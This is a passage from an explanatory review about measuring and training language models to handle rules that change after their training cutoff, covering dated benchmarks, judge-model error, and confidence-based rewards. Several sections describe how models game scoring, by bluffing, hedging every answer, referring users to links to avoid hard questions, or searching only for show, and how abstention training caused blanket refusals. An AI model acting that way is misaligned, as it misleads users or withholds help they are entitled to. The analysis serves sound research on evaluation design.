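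They also counted how often an answer matched the current facts but not the outdated answer key. This happened in 8% to 24% of cases across eight models, and the rate for GPT-4o mini was higher than most. This is the worst kind of error for a test about rules, because it penalises an assistant that looked up the rule and can reward one that didn't.

These estimates are rough. In a check of 105 looked-up answers, about one in ten didn't match the evidence the program had found, and such mistakes can make a correct answer key look outdated. The 64% figure is especially doubtful because it comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where even "current" answers chosen by coin toss would disagree with the key about half the time. TriviaQA, though two years older, came out at only 37%. The models were also mostly small ones from 2023 and 2024.

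BoolQ makes the problem worse by supplying a passage of text with each question. Without the passage, one Qwen model's answers matched current facts about 3 percentage points more often than they matched the old key, but with the passage they matched the old key 12 points more often. A test that includes documents therefore needs to date the documents as well as the answers.

### Two ways to keep a key current

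One approach is to generate the answer key from a database. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from tables in which every row has a start and an end date, so each row already contains most of a dated record. Its system, TDBench, requires a specification of which columns determine the answer at any given time. For example, the country and the office determine the name of a head of state, and the airport and the type of item would determine the limit on liquids.

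TDBench then writes database queries that combine those columns with a condition on time, such as "in force on this date" or "ended exactly four months before". Its 13 kinds of condition cover every way two periods can relate. GPT-4o turns each query into an ordinary question, and does so correctly about 91.5% of the time. Running the query gives the answer. If someone enters a new limit with its start date, every question that depends on it changes too.

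The system also checks the dates that models give in their explanations, which matters for law. Eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered questions about current same-sex marriage laws and similar facts.

| Topic | Right answer | Right answer and right dates |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage laws | 84% | 41% |
| Carbon taxes | 48% | 23% |
| Facts from Wikipedia | 57% | 35% |

On marriage law, about half of the right answers came with a wrong date. This does no harm to someone asking about today, but it would mislead someone asking about a past year. The models also handled conditions about start dates better than conditions about end dates, but the end date determines whether an answer is stale.

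With TDBench, someone still has to notice when a rule changes. A row with no end date means that the rule is still in force as far as the database's owner knows. If nobody was checking Gatwick's page in the summer of 2025, the row would have kept giving 100ml as the correct answer.

The other approach relies on people. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) presents FreshQA, a set of 600 questions collected from researchers and freelancers. The questions are sorted by whether their answers never change, change over years, or change within a year, with a separate group for questions that have a false premise. Each question has a date for its next review, which would suit rules well because a reviewer could check a car-park charge every April, for example. The set also includes questions whose answers stay the same, which a fair test needs. Questions about rules can have false premises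 too, such as "Now that Jersey has dropped the 100ml limit, can I take a full bottle of wine?"

Vu and colleagues mark every answer in two ways. Relaxed marking covers only the main answer, while Strict marking also rejects any answer with a false or outdated detail. Under Strict marking, an answer that begins "As of my knowledge cutoff" gets credit only if the fact clearly hasn't changed. An outdated answer therefore scores zero with or without a warning, and a right answer with a needless warning gets full credit. This is defensible as a test of knowledge, but it wouldn't show when assistants should warn users that a rule may have changed.

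Such a set is expensive to maintain. Kim and colleagues note that RealTimeQA, a similar test with weekly questions from the news, has stopped updating because of the cost of manual work. On the FreshLLMs page, FreshQA's maintainers promise updates weekly or on request, and a copy on the software index Ecosyste.ms shows a version from May 2025.

A cheaper option is to have models write new questions. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) produced 2,350 questions from one day's news for about $4, and human reviewers judged 92% of a sample to be clear. Each set gets a signature that records the date, the model that wrote it and that model's settings, so two teams can tell whether they used the same questions. Such a signature is even more important for tests about rules than for tests about news, because two versions of a rule test may have opposite answers to the same question. Unlike news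 stories, though, most changes to venue rules don't arrive daily with a date attached.

### Leaks into training data

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the text that developers use to train later models. A model may then give the right limit for Heathrow because it has seen the answer key, so its answer doesn't show how it would handle another airport. A model trained on an old copy of the key may instead learn an outdated answer. An assistant with web search may also find the key online.

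A model may have been exposed to data from after its stated training cutoff, as Vu and colleagues confirmed for ChatGPT and GPT-4. A tester should therefore ask the model about a rule with search turned off before counting the rule as one that changed after training. If the answer already gives the new version and its start date, the question belongs in another group.

Majithia and colleagues keep one part of CitizenQuery-UK private. A model that does much better on the public parts than on the private one was probably trained on them. A test about rules can also be protected by regularly adding recent changes. A model can't have memorised a limit that an airport introduced last week, though its developer can train the next model on it. Unchanged rules don't need this protection, because the model is supposed to have learned them already. But questions about them should be written in the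 same style as questions about new rules, so that the style doesn't reveal which rules have changed.

### Checking the judge

Marking thousands of answers by hand for each new model is impractical, so most of these tests use a language model as the judge. FreshQA's judge agreed with people on about 96% of answers, and TDBench's date-checking judge was right 91.1% of the time. Majithia and colleagues checked 100 outputs and describe the agreement on facts as strong, but give no figure.

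Even 91% can be too low for counting rare mistakes. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's answers are stale, and that the judge gets 9% of answers wrong in each direction. It will label as stale

0.05 × 0.91 + 0.95 × 0.09 = 0.13

or 13% of the answers, more than twice the true share. Most of the answers it labels stale will be fine. With a judge that is right 96% of the time, the figure is still almost 9%.

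If the testers know how often the judge errs in each direction, they can correct the total. To find out, they need to check a sample of answers by hand, but a random sample of 100 would contain only about five stale ones. It would be better to draw, say, 50 answers for each mark the judge gave, and to have two people mark them without seeing the judge's decision. Vu and colleagues had two people mark 100 answers without seeing the judge's decision, and the two agreed on 99% under Relaxed marking and 96% under Strict.

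A judge model also has a training cutoff. If it was trained before 2026, it may mark a correct answer wrong because its training data gave Heathrow's limit as 100ml, so its instructions should include the record and tell it to use nothing else. Testers can reduce the risk further by having the judge extract only the limit that the answer states and any warning that comes with it. An ordinary program can then compare that limit with the validity intervals, so the judge doesn't have to work out whether 1 June 2026 falls before or after 23 January.

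## How could models be trained to do this?

When a developer trains a model on text up to December 2024, the answers used to grade it come from the same period. Edinburgh Airport's liquids limit is 100ml in both, so training rewards the model for saying 100ml with confidence. To learn that this answer would be out of date eight months later, the model would need an example like a question from August 2025 with the answer "yes, 200ml is fine". That example didn't exist until the airport changed its rule, after training had ended.

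A developer can solve this for an old model by waiting. In December 2026, the developer can look up which rules changed in 2025 and 2026 and train the 2024 model on them. But few people will still be using that model, and the examples don't help with its successor, whose training text already covers the change at Edinburgh. The successor's outdated answers will be about rules that change after its own cutoff, and nobody can list those yet. The developer has to hope that a habit learned from one period's changes carries over to the next.

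A possible shortcut is to make a newer model act as if it were older. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model its memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year. These prompts may be useful for other purposes, but they're a poor way to teach caution about rules. The newer model can earn full marks by expressing doubt about Edinburgh and confidence about Manchester, using knowledge that a truly outdated model wouldn't have.

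Nobody appears to have published a training run on institutional rules, although a limited search could have missed one. The procedure below is a proposal that draws on experiments with other kinds of facts.

### A training procedure

1. Take a model and find out where its knowledge fades. The stated cutoff isn't enough, because Pęzik and colleagues found several partial cutoffs in some models. Ask about each rule with search turned off, and set aside any change the model already knows.
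2. Collect rules from a dated record: some that changed after the cutoff, similar ones that didn't, and some past disputes, so that the model doesn't learn that the newest rule always applies.
3. State the question date in the model's instructions, and vary it.
4. Let the model answer from memory, search, refer the person elsewhere, or combine these. The search tool should return only pages that were online on the question date.
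5. Have the model record how confident it is in its answer, in a field that only the grader sees.
6. Score each response against the version in force on the date at issue.
7. Have the model respond to each question several times, and adjust its parameters so that responses scoring above the average for that question become more likely. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, which means learning from scores instead of from model answers to copy.
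8. Test the result on changes later than any used in training.

With a model from 2024, the developer could train on the changes of 2025 and test on those of 2026.

### What the score should reward

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this teaches models to bluff. If a remembered rule has a 30% chance of being right, stating it scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because a model whose search fails still gains by guessing.

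The incentive can't be the whole explanation, because developers can evidently train models to be cautious despite it. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer questions about news that wasn't in its training data far more often than GPT-OSS-120B did, although their developers faced much the same benchmarks.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

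p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.9 makes a wrong answer cost 9 points. (For a threshold of 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) The threshold could be high for a question about visas and low for one about parking. The scheme has no obvious place, though, for an answer that gives the limit as of December 2024 and says why it may have changed.

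A reward based on stated confidence handles such answers better. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is the Brier score. It wouldn't work alone, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. With both parts, a model that is right with probability p and says so can expect p − p(1 − p), which is p². It therefore gains from being right more often as well as from being honest about its chances.

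Damani and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 20,000 questions that each needed facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph for a third of the questions and both for another third. They trained one copy of the model on right-or-wrong scores and another on the combined reward.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
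| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The combined reward barely reduced accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, right-or-wrong training left the model worse calibrated than no training, while the combined reward roughly halved the untrained model's calibration error to 0.21, which is still large. Rule changes are probably harder too, because a model can detect that a paragraph is missing from its prompt but not that an airport has published a notice since its training ended. It has to infer the risk of a change from the date and the kind of rule.

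### One training item

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Model's knowledge ends | Around December 2024 |
| Question date, given in the instructions | 1 August 2025 |
| Question | I'm flying from Edinburgh tomorrow. Can I take a 200ml bottle of shampoo in my cabin bag? |
| Date at issue | 2 August 2025 |
| Right answer | Yes. The airport ended the 100ml limit in July 2025 |
| Stale answer | No. Containers can hold at most 100ml |
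| Pages the search can return | Copies saved by 1 August 2025, including the airport's July notice and older pages that give 100ml |
| Official source | Edinburgh Airport's security page |
| Paired item | The same question about Manchester, where the answer is still no |

The scores below use the combined reward with two additions. A search lowers the score by 0.05, and a referral to the right page without an answer scores 0.1. Both amounts are only for illustration.

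| Response | Edinburgh | Manchester | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, the limit is 100ml," with 90% confidence | −0.81 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| "Probably not. The limit was 100ml in December 2024, but new scanners may have ended it," with 55% confidence | −0.30 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Link to the airport's page, no answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Search, then the right answer with 95% confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

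A confident answer from memory scores best on the Manchester item alone, and is a bad policy only because that item is paired with the Edinburgh one. Some items should have search turned off, because otherwise training won't push the model to learn the second response. The traveller never sees the confidence figure, so the grader also has to check that the wording matches it. An answer with 55% confidence that reads like a flat "no" should lose marks.

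### Learning the new rules instead of caution

If the Edinburgh question comes up often enough in training, the easiest way for a model to score well is to memorise that Edinburgh now allows 200ml bottles. The developer may see the higher score and conclude that the model has learned to check the rules. A year later, the model is as overconfident about the 2025 rules as it used to be about the 2024 ones.

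Scores can also rise because a model gets better at recalling what it has already stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of improvement in GPT-OSS-20B. Training with correct answers as the only reward raised the model's exact-match score on a set of trivia questions by 27.1%. In a test about rules, better recall would raise the score on unchanged rules without showing whether the model had become more cautious.

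Rules and institutions that the developer kept out of training would separate these possibilities:

| Test question | Model that memorised the new rules | Model that doubts everything | Model that learned when to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh in 2025, used in training | Right from memory | Searches or hedges | Searches or hedges |
| An unseen journal that changed its AI policy in 2025 | Stale and confident | Searches or hedges | Searches or hedges |
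| An unseen council that raised a charge in 2026 | Stale and confident | Searches or hedges | Searches or hedges |
| An unseen country whose voting age hasn't changed | Right from memory | Searches or hedges | Right from memory |

Testing on new institutions alone isn't enough, because similar institutions often change their rules at around the same time. A model trained on Edinburgh and Birmingham might guess correctly that Gatwick had followed, because it had learned about a trend among UK airports in 2025. That trend wouldn't help it guess a council's charges in 2026. Rules that change back are also useful tests. If an airport from the training set brought back its 100ml limit in 2026, as London City did in 2024, a model that had memorised the 2025 answer would be confidently wrong.

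Developers can lower the risk by using many institutions with only one or two questions each. They should also prefer questions like "What is the largest container I can take?" to yes-or-no questions. A model that guesses yes or no at random will be right half the time, and training will reinforce the lucky guesses.

### Training on dated text

Models might learn caution more easily if their training text carried dates. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) put a prefix such as "year: 2014" before text from news articles published between 2010 and 2018. They trained one copy of T5, a Google language model, with the prefixes and another on the same articles without them, then tested both on facts from 2019 and 2020. The copy trained with dates scored 22.2 out of 100 and the other scored 19.8, based on how much the words in their answers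 overlapped with those in the right answers.

Neither model could predict the facts that had changed. The advantage came from retaining the ones that hadn't. Another result is more useful for rules. When the researchers moved the year in the prefix forward, as far as 2029, the dated model's confidence fell faster for facts that had already changed during the training period than for facts that had stayed the same. In effect, it had learned roughly which facts tend to change, although nobody had labelled them. In a separate test with 86 handwritten questions, its uncertainty also grew most for things that change every year, such as the site of a basketball all-star game, but after 2022 it began to grow for landmarks too.

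A rule's publication date can differ from the date it takes effect. The British government's announcement of December 2022 would carry the prefix "year: 2022", though its deadline for airports was June 2024. Ideally, the prefix for a rule would give the period when the rule applies, but most web pages don't state it.

A model can also have read about a change and still give the old answer. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, found that Llama 2 70B's answers best matched the facts of 2019, although its training text ran to September 2022. After they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 5,000 questions with the answers for 2022, its score against the 2022 answers rose from 17.2 to 27.9. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages from the training questions, so the model was probably making better use of what it had already read instead of learning new facts.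 A prompt that named the year and gave five examples did nearly as well, at 27.4.

Zhao and colleagues chose the 5,000 questions from those the model could sometimes already answer correctly, because teaching a model to state facts it never learned may encourage it to invent others. A developer who fine-tuned a 2024 model to reply "yes, Edinburgh ended the limit in July 2025" from memory would run that risk. This is a good reason to reward the model for its own searches and estimates instead of giving it answers to copy.

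In another version, the model first stated the year of its latest knowledge about the question and then answered, which is close to the dated wording that suits rules. It scored somewhat lower against the 2022 answers, at 25.7, but its answers were the most likely to have been right in some year. A model aligned to a single year is less suited to past disputes. The model tuned to 2022 scored 23.7 against the 2021 answers, compared with 29.2 for one tuned to 2021.

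Newer models still have the problem. Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 on 1 July 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested whether 67 models would use the new provinces. At least 20 had learned about the reform. When asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised this to as much as 100%. For most models, the same date worked less well in the system prompt, where assistants normally get it. So step 3 of the procedure should put the date in the system prompt, and the rewards should favor answers that use it.

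Phan and Nguyen's data could also serve as a ready-made test, because it stores the old answer to most changed questions and includes districts' former subdivisions that the reform left unchanged. The data covers only one event, so it can't test whether a model's caution carries over to other kinds of change.

### An attempt to train abstention

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closest to the proposed procedure. They trained small models to answer questions about dated facts, or to reply "No Answer" when no answer was right. For example, "No Answer" is the right reply to a question about who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, because she had been divorced since 1965. After reinforcement learning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 43.4% of answers exactly right on the easier of two question sets, compared with 40.0% for GPT-4o.

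Training the model to abstain went badly. It rarely declined to answer when 12.4% of the training questions had no answer, but declined every time when the share was 50%.

The reward may explain both results. A right answer earned up to 2 points, a correct "No Answer" earned 1, and any mistake earned 0. For a model that can't tell the questions apart, always answering pays if

2 × share it would answer correctly > share with no answer

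When 12.4% of the questions are unanswerable, the model has to get only about 6% of all the questions right for answering to earn more reward than abstaining. At 50%, it has to get 25% right, which may have been too much for a small model early in training. The same could happen with rules if the share of changed rules in training is very different from the share in people's questions. Penalizing wrong answers, as the combined reward does, gives the model more incentive to distinguish between questions.

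The training also failed to carry over to a set of general reading questions. Of the 1,531 questions that had no answer, the untrained model correctly declined 1,266 and the trained model declined 11. The untrained model had been far too cautious, declining 1,047 questions that did have answers, but the training overcorrected.

### How a model could game the score

If the grader accepts "please check before you travel" as a warning, the model will learn to add that sentence to every answer. The combined reward discourages this, since the hedged answer about Manchester scores 0.80 instead of 0.99. The developer should also ask the trained model about things that never change, such as the boiling point of water, to see whether it adds caveats to those answers too.

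If a model gets a fixed reward for giving only a link, it can learn to avoid hard questions by referring users elsewhere. An honest best guess earns an expected reward of p², where p is the model's probability that the guess is correct, so the model does better by giving only the link whenever p² is less than the fixed reward.

| Reward for a bare link | The model does best to give only the link when its confidence is below |
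|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 89% |

If developers generously reward an assistant for referring users to a website because that seems safe, it will do so with nearly everyone. They should also reward a link only if it leads to the page that answers the question, or the model will learn to give home pages.

If the score rewards searching, a model can also search just for show and then write what it would have written anyway. It is better to subtract a penalty for each search and reward only the answer. With a penalty of 0.05, a search that raises the chance of being right from 55% to 95% is worthwhile because it adds 0.60 to the expected score, but one that raises it from 94% to 95% isn't, because it adds only 0.02. Testers can check whether the model uses what it finds by replacing the airport's current notice with an old one and seeing whether the answer changes.

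Training should include some search results that suggest a question has no answer. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, such evidence makes models much better at declining unanswerable questions. Needless searching also compounds over long conversations, so training on single questions may miss part of the problem.

### Updating the model instead

A developer could instead try to put each new rule into the model through *knowledge editing*, which changes what a model says about a particular fact without retraining it. *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) tested four editing methods on facts that had really changed, such as who led a country or which club a footballer played for. Each model had between 41 and 60 outdated facts. The scores combine success on the original questions and on rewordings of them.

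| Method | How it works | GPT-2 | GPT-J | Llama 2 Chat | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Rewrites the parameters behind one fact at a time | 17% | 11% | 4% | 0% |
| MEMIT | Rewrites parameters in several layers for many facts at once | 33% | 83% | 77% | 0% |
| SERAC | Stores new facts outside the model and decides when to use them | 4% | 0% | 36% | Not given |
| IKE | Puts the current fact in the prompt | 49% | 97% | 18% | 92% |

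Mousavi and colleagues call the methods' performance "very limited", which fits ROME and SERAC better than it fits MEMIT on two of the models. Mistral's 0% is worse than it looks, because after the edits the model no longer produced meaningful text. IKE has the highest scores, but it gives the model the right answer along with the question, so it is closer to a search that always finds the right answer than to an edit. The study also didn't test whether an edit changes answers about related facts. For example, someone who edits the Edinburgh limit would want the answer about clear plastic bags to change too.

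A more basic drawback of editing for rules is that somebody has to notice each change first. They could then add the new page to a search index instead, which keeps the source and the date. An edit that replaces the old rule also leaves the model less able to help with a past dispute.

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, tried to avoid that loss by storing both versions of a fact in a small model's parameters and giving it the current time as a separate input. The facts were invented personal details, such as a preference that changed from Boston to Seattle. In an early test the model recalled 92 of 100 facts. The main test used 62 pairs of questions, one before and one after each change, at a time gap left out of training. The model got none of the pairs right. It got 59 right when its prompt included the full dated history, and all 62 when a search fetched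 four dated records. This is one small model with artificial data, but the result is a warning for the training procedure, which depends on a model applying what it learned about time to gaps it hasn't seen.

Continued training on text labeled with its date looks more promising. Dhingra and colleagues updated a model trained this way with articles from 2019, mixed in equal parts with older ones. After 10,000 steps it matched a model retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps, and it lost little of its knowledge of older facts. The version trained without dates forgot more of them. Shorter updates would let developers narrow the gap between a model's training cutoff and the date a question is asked, but they can't help when the question is about rules from a different date.
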